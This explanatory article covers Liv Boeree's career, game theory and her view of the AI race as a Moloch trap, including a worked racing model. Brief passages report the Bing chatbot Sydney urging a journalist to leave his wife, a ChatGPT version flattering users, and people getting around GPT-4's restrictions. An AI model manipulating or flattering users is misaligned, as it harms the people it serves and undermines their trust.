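# Liv Boeree on Moloch, Competition and the AI Race

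## Who is Liv Boeree, and how did poker lead her to AI risk?

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player who hosts the Win-Win podcast. She argues that many of the world's large problems, including the race to build powerful artificial intelligence, come from badly designed competition, in which each competitor acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. She calls the force behind such contests Moloch, a name she took from the blogger Scott Alexander.

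Boeree graduated from the University of Manchester in 2005 with a degree in physics and astrophysics. She meant to go on to a doctorate but changed her plans because of student debt. She began applying to television game shows for the money, she told the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, a podcast interview from early 2024. One show taught poker to beginners to see which personality type learned the game best, with £100,000 for the winner. She lost, but she put physics on hold and became a professional poker player.

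Her best-known win came in 2010, when an Icelandic volcano closed European airspace and left her stranded in the south of France. She took a train to a European Poker Tour event in Italy, won a €5,000 seat through a €500 qualifying tournament, and beat a field of about 1,200. She told that story in August 2022 in *Liv Boeree*, episode 314 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. She later won a World Series of Poker bracelet, and the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* introduces her as the only woman to hold both titles.

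Boeree retired from poker in 2019, some years after she had stopped enjoying it. Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gains are other players' losses. The players as a group never get richer, and a casino's fee makes them slightly poorer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she recalled wondering whether she would be remembered on her tombstone for playing "slightly more optimally than her next opponent". She had kept playing partly to collect titles that she now regards as arbitrary targets. She went on to make videos about game theory, then gave a TED talk on AI in 2023 and started her own podcast.

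### Lessons from the poker table

Boeree's first lesson concerns luck. Over ten hands against her interviewer, she said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she might come out ahead only 52 or 53 per cent of the time; over 10,000 hands, 98 or 99 per cent. The figures fit together. A player's expected profit grows in proportion to the number of hands, n, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of n. The chance of being ahead is therefore roughly Φ(d√n), where d is the average profit per hand divided by its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 53 per cent chance after ten hands implies a d of about 0.024, and the same d gives 99 per cent after 10,000. (Starting from 52 per cent, the answer is 94.)

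The result of one poker hand is very weak evidence of how good the decision behind it was. A player who calls a bet correctly and loses has still played well, and needs to be able to recognize that. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, Boeree contrasted poker with chess, where both players see the whole board and the better one nearly always wins. She thinks poker is the closer model of business, philanthropy and life in general. She bases this on her own experience and that of her friends, and grants that poker also attracts people who already like to think in probabilities.

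Poker players must also consider several explanations at once. Boeree gave Topol the example of an opponent who bets heavily just after an ace appears on the table. He may have an ace, or he may want her to think he does. The bet is evidence of an ace only to the extent that he is more likely to make it with one than without, and even a careful player is never certain. Boeree sees a role for instinct, but mainly in situations that a person has faced many times. For rare and irreversible choices, she prefers explicit numerical estimates, even if the margin of error is wide.

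Outside poker, she recommends betting on disagreements, which she described to Hear This Idea as "a tax on nonsense". People who have to bet on a claim often soften it. Igor Kurganov, a poker player who sometimes co-hosts her podcast, once said he was still fit from his running days, and a friend doubted it. They haggled over a time, which turned his vague boast into a testable claim, and settled on an even-money bet that he could run a mile in seven minutes, which he won. She objects to bets that pay vulnerable people to harm themselves.

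### Equilibrium, bluffing and poker machines

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Boeree explains it with rock, paper, scissors. If both players pick each move at random a third of the time, neither can do better by switching. A player who throws rock too often is no longer playing the equilibrium strategy, and an alert opponent will start throwing more paper.

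In poker the same logic governs bluffing, which means betting on a weak hand as though it were strong. Opponents of a player who never bluffs learn to fold whenever she bets, so her good hands earn little; if she bluffs all the time, they call. The right frequency depends on the size of the bet. Take the simplest case, with one bet left to make and an opponent whose cards beat a bluff but lose to a real hand. The pot holds P and she bets B. By calling, the opponent wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. If a share q of her bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

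q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives q = B / (P + 2B).

For a bet the size of the pot, q is one third. At that ratio the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, and cannot exploit her.

Players call this style "game theory optimal". Boeree points out that it minimises losses but does not always earn the most. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who sticks to the equilibrium and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A player can earn more against a weak opponent by departing from the equilibrium to exploit mistakes, but then becomes exploitable too. Professionals now learn the ratios from solvers, programs that play enormous numbers of hands against themselves until the strategies settle. Boeree told Hear This Idea that a solution took about eight hours in 2015 or 2016 and more recently as little as ten seconds. She advises newcomers against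 trying to make a living from the game.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, showed in 2017 how far human habits were from the equilibrium. Its co-creator, Tuomas Sandholm, described the match on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. His team invited four of the ten best specialists to a Pittsburgh casino for 20 days to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form with no cap on bets. They planned 120,000 hands, enough for skill to outweigh luck, and Libratus won.

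The size of Libratus's bets startled the professionals. According to Boeree, people usually bet less than the pot and almost never more than twice the pot, whereas Libratus might bet a tenth of the pot or six times the pot. The formula above helps to explain why neither size is absurd. A player betting six times the pot can bluff nearly once for every real hand (q = 6/13), while only one in twelve bets of a tenth of the pot can be a bluff. Each size needs its own defence, and the humans had practised few of them. Boeree suspects that this led them to make large errors. She agreed with her Hear This Idea interviewer's suggestion that AI systems negotiating for people might use equally alien tactics.

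Libratus could only play poker. In February 2026, Boeree turned to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in an episode of *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* with John Schultz, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. For a project called Game Arena, DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle had run 900,000 hands of poker between models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Oran Kelly (2026) presented poker as a test of how models handle risk and hidden information, and named Boeree among the commentators for a three-day tournament between the top eight. Kelly's announcement appeared on the opening day, and neither it nor Boeree's description of the episode gives a winner. Boeree disclosed that the episode was a paid partnership, her first, and that she had a direct financial incentive, but said the views were her own.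 The disclosure matters because DeepMind is one of the competitors in the race she criticises.

A month later, a separate test, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), matched language models against a tougher opponent, a program that approximates equilibrium play. The program had beaten Slumbot, the champion of a 2018 computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 4.1. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and a player who always folded would lose 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck makes the results of such matches noisy, as it does with Boeree's ten hands, so the benchmark applies a statistical correction that reaches the same confidence with a tenth as many hands.

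### From effective altruism to AI

Around 2014, Boeree encountered effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. A group of Swiss philosophers presented its arguments to her and several other poker players. She particularly credits Stefan Huber, who was playing poker to donate much of his winnings. That same year, she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players to give to charities chosen for their cost-effectiveness. Her standard example is malaria bed nets, which she estimates save a life for about $5,000.

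The organisation had raised "over $14,000,000" by July 2022, according to the page for her interview on tim.blog. Hear This Idea later gave the same figure, so it is better read as a minimum than as a current total. Boeree is also an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, according to *Liv Boeree*, her speaker page at the Institute of Art and Ideas.

Effective altruists choose causes much as a poker player chooses bets, by multiplying what is at stake by the probability. Boeree explained the reasoning to Topol. A donor can start with people dying now of a preventable disease, or look thirty years ahead and count a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe as a tenth of the deaths it would cause. Someone who cares about animal suffering may conclude that factory farming comes first. Someone who thinks that AI is advancing fast while safety falls behind may put AI first,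 as many in the movement did years before the wider public noticed.

The analogy with poker is weaker here because a player can test her percentages over thousands of hands, but nobody gets a second sample of a global catastrophe. Boeree faced this problem when she discussed nuclear weapons on the Lex Fridman Podcast. She counted 11 or 12 near misses but said nobody knows how likely each was to end in war. She called deterrence a Nash equilibrium, but a precarious one, like a ball balanced on top of a hill. She is right that an equilibrium can be precarious, because the definition only requires that no side can gain by deliberately changing its own strategy, and a faulty radar reading could still start a war.

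That interview took place three months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was not yet her chief worry. She said biological threats concerned her most, because she thought people had a real chance of preventing the worst of them. She criticized a proposal to collect dangerous viruses from the wild and publish their genomes, and complained that proposed US funding for pandemic preparedness had shrunk from $60 billion to $2 billion. AI troubled her less emotionally. She thought that if an AI wiped out humanity for some higher purpose, the universe might at least produce something interesting afterward, whereas an engineered plague would only kill. The idea still saddened her, because she thought a truly wise machine should be able to create abundance and leave people some room.

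She already had mixed feelings about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. She thought the strongest case for building it was that humanity might not survive its other traps without some very wise means of coordination. But she thought the effort to build it had become a trap too. She said it "was fine 10 years ago when it was just DeepMind", but then rivals appeared, and whichever company traded safety for speed would gain the advantage. If Western governments stopped the companies within their reach, the others would continue. She saw no clean solution, though she took some comfort from knowing people at DeepMind who understood the problem.

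Her other concern was alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people want. Boeree cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could choose terrible goals and still be superb at achieving them. His argument answers the hope many people have that a sufficiently intelligent machine will also be wise enough to choose good goals. Boeree wanted a guarantee that an intelligent system would have good goals, and more time to find one.

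By early 2024 Boeree's work centred on AI, and the comparisons she drew with poker had become less flattering. She told Topol that she had needed a cutthroat, borderline psychopathic streak to win at poker. She thinks that attitude does little harm in a game with clear boundaries, where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders are almost unaffected. But she had begun to hear the same attitude from the head of a large technology company when the subject was AI.

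## What does she mean by "Moloch"?

Moloch, Boeree's name for the force behind bad competition, is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrifice their children, which Leviticus forbids. Boeree adds a motive in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where she described a war-obsessed cult that gave up what it loved most in return for military power. Leviticus does not mention war, and she granted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody knows whether the cult existed. Her use of the name depends only on the bargain, in which people sacrifice something they value to win at something narrower.

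Twentieth-century artists placed Moloch in the modern city. In the film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero watches a machine kill the workers who keep a gleaming city running, and has a vision of the machine as Moloch. In the second part of his poem "Howl" (1956), Allen Ginsberg cursed a Moloch with smokestacks and armies, "whose blood is running money". Many readers take this Moloch to be capitalism.

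In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) agreed that capitalism was a big part of it but thought the poem raised the wider question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. He imagined a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the rules but obeys them because they expect the others to enforce them, so no dictator is needed. Alexander called such situations multipolar traps and listed ten more realistic ones, including arms races.

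Boeree has said the essay may be her favourite piece of writing, and she credits it with inspiring her to start making videos about the problem. She renamed multipolar traps "Moloch traps" and put competition at the centre of the idea. She also extended the term to cover a state of mind. She told Clearer Thinking that bad incentives do not always start the spiral by themselves, and that often a few people must first be self-interested enough to do the harmful thing, which then makes it hard for anyone else to resist.

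### The fish farms

Alexander's clearest example, which Boeree often retells, is a lake with a thousand competing fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Waste from any one farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If k farms operate without filters, the monthly profits are:

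without a filter: 1,000 − k

with a filter: 700 − k

| Farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Suppose k farms have already switched off their filters and one more farmer is deciding whether to join them. If he does, his monthly profit goes from 700 − k to 1,000 − (k + 1), a gain of $299 whatever the value of k, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700. Once all thousand farmers have switched off their filters, their combined monthly profit has fallen from $700,000 to zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a farmer who switched his filter back on alone would lose $299 a month.

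The $999 that each polluter costs the others is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. At first the polluters profit at their neighbours' expense. Once 300 farms have stopped filtering, the polluters earn the same $700 they did when everyone filtered. If any more farms stop, every farmer is worse off than at the start. This sequence fits Boeree's remark on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Moloch poses as a god of win-lose but is really a god of lose-lose.

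A voluntary agreement does not solve the problem. In Alexander's story, all the farmers except one man sign a pact to use filters. He then earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the pact starts to break down. Each farmer would like a pact, but would prefer to stay outside it while the others comply.

With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma. The police press two prisoners to inform on each other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. Boeree calls this the simplest form of Moloch and describes the usual trap as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

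She also likes the example of a seated stadium crowd. A few people near the front stand up for a better view, and those behind them then have to stand to see anything. Soon everyone has tired legs and nobody has a better view than before, but the stadium is too noisy for them to agree to sit down.

### Beauty filters and angry headlines

Boeree began her films with a small case from her own life. In *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a video interview with the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, she pointed viewers to two of the films, "The Beauty Wars" and "The Media Wars".

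"The Beauty Wars" is about beauty filters, software that subtly adjusts the features of a face in a photograph. Boeree was trying to build a following on Instagram and noticed that filtered pictures got more likes. When she went back to originals she had loved, she no longer liked them, or her own face. She also felt that she was misleading her followers, who might think less of themselves by comparison. Other influencers told her that filters made them feel terrible too, but there were too many of them to stop together. She told Hear This Idea that influencers can feel this pressure even if their rivals don't use filters, as long as they believe their rivals do.

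The filter changed what Boeree liked, whereas the fish farmers want money from start to finish. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a closely related process "value capture", in which people encounter a simplified version of their values, often a number, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Someone who takes up exercise for their health, for instance, may end up caring about weight instead. If likes can do the same to a person's idea of her own face, she may stop noticing what she has given up, which makes the trap harder to leave.

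Boeree's evidence for the harm to self-image is her own reaction and her conversations with other influencers, which cannot show how common the harm is. The related claim that filters push women towards the same face has firmer support. Swinburne's *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery* (2025) describes a study that quantified a "digital beauty template" in Instagram's filters that favours white standards of beauty. Competition for likes could produce such a template, but so could filter designers' shared tastes.

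Her own experience also suggests that this trap is fairly weak. She told Clearer Thinking that she gained followers by making a point of refusing filters. A public refusal may attract attention only while it is rare, but her selfless choice did not bring the penalty that the theory predicts.

"The Media Wars" is about the competition for attention. Boeree set out its argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, while she was working on it under the title "The Attention Wars". Newspapers, social media platforms and individual influencers all need attention to earn advertising money, and a story spreads only if people react to it by commenting or sharing. She thinks anger works best for this, because frightened or disgusted people tend to turn away while angry people join in. Publishers who avoid enraging headlines therefore lose attention to those who use them. The internet made this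 worse by letting anyone join a competition once limited to a few large media companies. As a result, she thinks, almost any topic, however harmless, splits people into two hostile camps.

Game theory can show why publishers who compete for engagement adopt whatever works, but not that anger works best. If jokes worked best, the same competition would produce jokes instead. Boeree said studies supported her ranking of the emotions but didn't name any. When she equated virality with Moloch, Fridman objected that good things can go viral too. She agreed that they sometimes do, but said the present system favours bad ones. She blamed the advertising model in particular, because a site funded by ads earns more each time a user returns, whereas a subscription brings in the same amount whether someone visits once or 500 times a month.

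### Healthy competition and win-win

Boeree calls competition neutral and says that by and large it drives progress. Her test is whether each competitor's reward is aligned with the good of the whole. The fish farms fail this test because switching off a filter earns the farmer $299 a month but costs the farms as a group $700. If a regulator fined each polluter more than $299 a month, the farms would pass and could still compete just as hard.

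Her favourite example of healthy competition is the Olympics, where the number of medals is fixed but people in every country enjoy the contest. She also mentions the rival teams at the CERN physics laboratory, who raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results. When Greenberg brought up doping on Clearer Thinking, Boeree agreed that it was a Moloch trap inside a healthy contest. She said cheating spreads when prizes are large, penalties are small, oversight is weak, there are many competitors, and nobody knows what the others are doing. She imagined a runner who thinks each of his 30 rivals has a 5 per cent chance of doping. The chance that at least one of them is doping is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent, so the runner can easily persuade himself that the race is already unfair, even if most of his rivals are clean.

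She prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" to the game theorists' "positive-sum" and "negative-sum". Game theorists call chess zero-sum, like poker, because they count only the result. Boeree wants to count everything else as well, such as a friendship that grows out of the game. The host of Hear This Idea gave another reason to keep the two sets of terms separate: a game may offer large gains from cooperation even though its only equilibrium is for the players to betray each other. In the fish farm example, cooperation would earn the farms $700,000 a month, but at the equilibrium they earn nothing.

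Boeree acknowledges that defining "the good of the whole" takes moral philosophy, though she thinks most people can tell good outcomes from bad ones by intuition. Intuition is less helpful for deciding who belongs to the whole. Two shops in a price war are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains customers by undercutting the other but both end up with lower profits. This is a Moloch trap for the shopkeepers, but their customers get lower prices, and an agreement to end the price war would be a cartel. The original dilemma is ambiguous in the same way because, as Greenberg pointed out, the public may well want the prisoners to confess.

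Boeree invented a character called WinWin, formally named Omnia, as the opposite of Moloch. Her Moloch wears red and black and cares only about winning the game in front of it. WinWin, who wears purple and turquoise, also loves games but keeps competition within limits so that its side effects stay good. Boeree borrows a distinction from the book *Finite and Infinite Games* between playing to win, as Moloch does, and playing so that everyone can keep playing, as WinWin does.

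On Hear This Idea, she offered a much broader definition, which she called philosophical musing. She defined Moloch as whatever permanently curtails the growth of complexity, and win-win as whatever enables more of it. She was thinking of a universe that a misaligned AI had filled with paper clips, which struck her as boring above all. She contrasted it with Earth, which she said is so rich that it would be very hard to simulate.

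The host replied that white noise is also complex. By one standard measure, the length of a thing's shortest exact description, random static is more complex than a rainforest. Boeree answered that she meant a mixture of pattern and randomness, in which randomness lets new things appear and pattern gives them meaning. They settled on the image of milk stirred into coffee. The separate layers and the final uniform brown liquid are simple, but the swirls in between are complex.

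The image conveys what she values but provides no way to measure it, and her two definitions can conflict. Predators and prey have pushed each other to evolve speed, camouflage, venom and armour, with terrible suffering along the way. That contest has greatly increased the complexity of life, so it seems to count as a win-win under the broad definition, but probably not under her test of healthy competition.

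### Is Moloch behind the biggest problems?

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Moloch is "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, including climate change, the destruction of the Amazon rainforest, the decline of trust online and the race to build AGI. She also calls it the "generator function" of existential risk, a phrase she took from Schmachtenberger for one process that keeps producing different dangers. She excludes asteroid strikes, which involve no competition, and killings by people who enjoy hurting others, which come from sadism. She was unsure whether violent ideologies count, since they might spread because they are good at spreading.

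She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Moloch is always negative, "by definition". That definition rules out any example of Moloch doing good, but her claim about how many of the big problems really have this structure still needs testing.

Some of her examples fit the idea only loosely. She told Topol that packaging companies do not want to fill the oceans with plastic, but use cheap materials because their competitors will if they do not. On Alexander's lake, the polluters bear all the damage, so every farmer would gain from a rule that bound them all. Most of the damage from plastic, however, falls on people and animals outside the packaging business. The companies might earn more without a rule than with one, even if it applied to all of them equally. If so, they are harming outsiders rather than trapping one another, and they have a reason to oppose the rule.

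Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point blog reply, accepts that bad incentives cause many problems but argues that Alexander makes them look too hard to escape. In the country of electric shocks, someone would eventually tell their family that the rules were nonsense. The family would not kill them, word would spread among people who trusted each other, and the system would collapse. The reply also argues that some of Alexander's other examples have different causes. Early farmers who ruined their health did not understand diet, and the owners of dangerous sweatshops may just not care much about their workers.

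Nintil's most important objection is that people rarely play a prisoner's dilemma only once. The fish farms show how much this matters. Suppose each farmer keeps his filter on as long as everyone else does, and switches it off for good as soon as anyone cheats. A cheat then earns $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, while an honest farmer earns $700 every month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars to him today, honesty pays when

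700 / (1 − δ) ≥ 999,

which is true for any δ above about 0.30. Only an extraordinarily impatient farmer would cheat. But the threat works only if the others can detect one polluter from a $1 drop in their profits, and if they are then willing to wreck the whole lake to punish him. Two neighbours might manage that. A thousand strangers probably could not, which supports Boeree's view that large numbers and poor information make traps worse.

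She is also less pessimistic about human nature than the name Moloch suggests. She thinks people are cooperative by default and that early tribes kept selfish members in check through gossip and expulsion. She fears these defences may fail against someone with enough technological power to ruin things for everyone.

Boeree told Hear This Idea that she gives blind economic forces a personality because people remember stories and like to have a villain. She does not believe in a real demon. The device is useful because it draws attention to what an influencer, a cattle farmer and an arms manufacturer may have in common, and explains how decent people can produce a result that none of them wants. Alexander adds that imagining the system as a person makes it easier to notice how little it behaves like one.

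The drawback is that one name covers problems with different remedies. The citizens who shock themselves need only learn that everyone else wants to stop, because once they all stopped, nobody would have a reason to start again. The fish farmers already know they would all be better off with filters, but they would still need inspections and fines. The packaging companies may need pressure from outsiders.

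Players can also use a villain called Moloch as an excuse. Boeree partly guards against this by counting the mindset of those who defect first as part of Moloch, and by insisting that some traps are harder to escape than others. A government with ten nuclear weapons may have no safe way to stop building more when its rival has a hundred, whereas an influencer can post the unfiltered photograph.

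## Why does she call the AI race a Moloch trap?

In October 2023, Boeree gave a talk called "The dark side of competition in AI" at a TED meeting devoted to artificial intelligence. She started with beauty filters and clickbait, then argued that AI companies were falling into the same kind of trap. Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, a summary of the talk, lists computing power, funding and talent as the things they are racing for. She went over the reasoning again with Eric Topol, whose page dates their conversation to January 2023. The year must be 2024, because they discuss both the TED meeting and Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. Her argument has four steps:

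1. The first company to build more powerful AI can expect large rewards, and its investors want them soon.
2. Safety testing takes time.
3. A cautious company expects that if it waits, a less cautious rival will release a powerful system first.
4. The cautious company therefore speeds up. Its rivals reason the same way, and all of them spend less time on safety.

The steps work even if every leader means well. A chief executive who trusts only her own team to build AI safely has an extra reason to hurry, because she thinks a rival's victory would be dangerous.

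In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Boeree added a pressure from inside the companies. She said she knows leaders at some of the AI labs who would like to test their products for longer but fear losing engineers who want their names on the newest and best models. Her evidence is private conversation, which outsiders cannot check, and executives have an obvious reason to tell a worried friend that they have no choice.

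### The players and the game

Boeree blames the mindset of some leaders as well as the structure of the game. Her example is a remark by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, whom she quoted in her talk without naming him. In February 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine to challenge Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Nadella said (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Boeree recognised her old poker-table attitude in the remark, and she thinks it is the wrong attitude for people building something that they may not be able to control.

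The remark is fairly weak evidence about how Nadella thinks about powerful AI. He was talking about web search, which Google had dominated for years, and a serious challenger might well have been good for users. Later that year he put the remark down to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). The Bing chatbot's behaviour after its launch is better evidence for Boeree's argument. Within days, it was calling itself Sydney and urging a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Boeree told The Last Invention that Microsoft had clearly released it before it was ready.

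It matters which of her two causes is stronger. When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who works on game theory and AI alignment praised it but questioned its emphasis on leaders' willingness to stop playing Moloch's game, since a chief executive who tried might be fired. The researcher guessed that the most important factor is how much a leader would lose by refusing. If so, replacing a ruthless executive with a wise one would change little until leaders had less to lose.

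### What if alignment is easy?

Boeree told Topol that if it were "trivially easy" to align powerful AI with the best of humanity and to prevent accidents, she would want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. But she thinks it is not easy, and that nobody should want to go faster in the wrong direction. She also worries that people who want to do harm could get hold of a system that works perfectly.

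Alignment might fall somewhere between trivially easy and dangerously hard. Like aircraft safety, it might be a difficult problem that companies solve under ordinary commercial pressure, because customers avoid products that fail. Boeree's talk included a similar case, in which carmakers compete to build safer cars. To show that the AI race is a trap, she needs the stronger claim that dangerous flaws can stay hidden until after release, or that they mostly harm people other than the customer.

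Topol raised the opposing view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, who expect humans to stay in charge as AI improves. Boeree said she deeply hoped they were right but had not seen a compelling argument from them. She said that when the stakes are this high and the people at risk never agreed to the gamble, the builders should have to prove that their systems will do exactly what the builders want. She pointed out that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, yet users found ways around its restrictions within days.

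Boeree's reply puts the burden of proof on the builders but does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, which a poker player would normally want to know. GPT-4's failures show that a developer can test hard and still miss a lot, but not that people would lose control of a more capable system. Boeree also did not say how small a risk would be acceptable. In expected deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to the certain loss of eight million, so even a small probability could justify great caution. But no developer of a complex technology could prove with certainty that it is safe.

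### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made much the same argument mathematically ten years before the talk. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

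A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.54, even though one in five of its victories would end in disaster. The other team has the same incentive, and they reach equilibrium at a safety level of 0.5, where each still wins half the time but half of all victories end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff falls to 0.25, so both end up worse off by acting in their individual interest, as the fish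 farmers did.

The general formula comes from weighing up a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster, while the advantage of moving ahead of a rival stays the same. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero for a single team, 50 per cent for two, 75 per cent for four and 87.5 per cent for eight, so the second team adds more risk than the next six combined. The upward trend fits Boeree's remark to Clearer Thinking that as more companies join the race, each has a stronger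 incentive to put its resources into progress rather than safety.

The higher the enmity, the more of the prize depends on who wins. With two teams and μ = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the danger. Boeree's view of the United States and China shows how hard lowering enmity may be. She told The Last Invention that if there were no other option she would rather the United States won, because she prefers Western values such as personal freedom, but she doubts that anyone can win under current conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which corresponds to high enmity in the model.

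The model's most surprising result concerns information. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning without taking risks. If capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which becomes its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore holds back only if s is no greater than Δ/e.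 With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, any safety level above 0.2 gives the second team a reason to overtake the leader.

This result is in tension with Boeree's statement on Clearer Thinking that Moloch "thrives on" imperfect information, though the two claims are partly about different things. Her example was doping, where a reliable drug test would reassure suspicious runners, while the model is about knowing who is ahead. Inspections showing that rival companies were following a safety rule could therefore ease the race, while published test scores showing that they were nearly tied could make it worse. Boeree seemed to sense the difficulty later in the same interview, when she asked whether near-perfect information about an opponent's nuclear weapons would make the situation more or less volatile.

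Secrecy is not an easy remedy either. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can keep rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it makes public debate about the risks harder.

The model shows that Boeree's steps are consistent, but it assumes that being less careful always makes a team faster. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety to build anything that works in the real world. The model also ends the race at the first powerful AI, so teams can't use the fish farmers' best defence, which is the threat to punish a cheat the next month. Real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. The model therefore fits better the closer the race comes to a single decisive breakthrough.

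*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the payoffs instead. It agrees that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that winning may be worth less than racers think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, racing is a mistake even for a purely selfish competitor, and one that understood this would slow down without waiting for a treaty. The trap Boeree describes would then consist largely of false beliefs about the prize.

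### Does competition shorten safety testing?

In November 2023, Boeree told Clearer Thinking that the race to AGI had been a "one horse race" with only DeepMind until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined in turn. Those four were only the front runners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and Elon Musk had launched xAI a few months before she spoke. In late 2026 all four of her companies are still competing, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have made the field more international and, as she feared, larger.

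Boeree's examples for The Last Invention were a Google image generator that produced black Nazis, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the chatbot Sydney. All three reached the public with faults their makers had not intended. They show that testing was inadequate, but not that more competitors lead to less testing, since a company with no rivals might also have missed the faults.

A case from 2025 bears more directly on her argument and involves OpenAI, whose six months of testing she had described to Topol. That April, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was close to release. People familiar with the process told her that tests had become less thorough as the company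 tried to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A shorter test can be just as good, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about cause. People played a game in which they chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so players didn't know exactly when it would end. The experiment tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove them to the unsafe option. This supports the third and fourth steps of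 Boeree's argument, although players in a game have far less to lose than a company or its neighbours.

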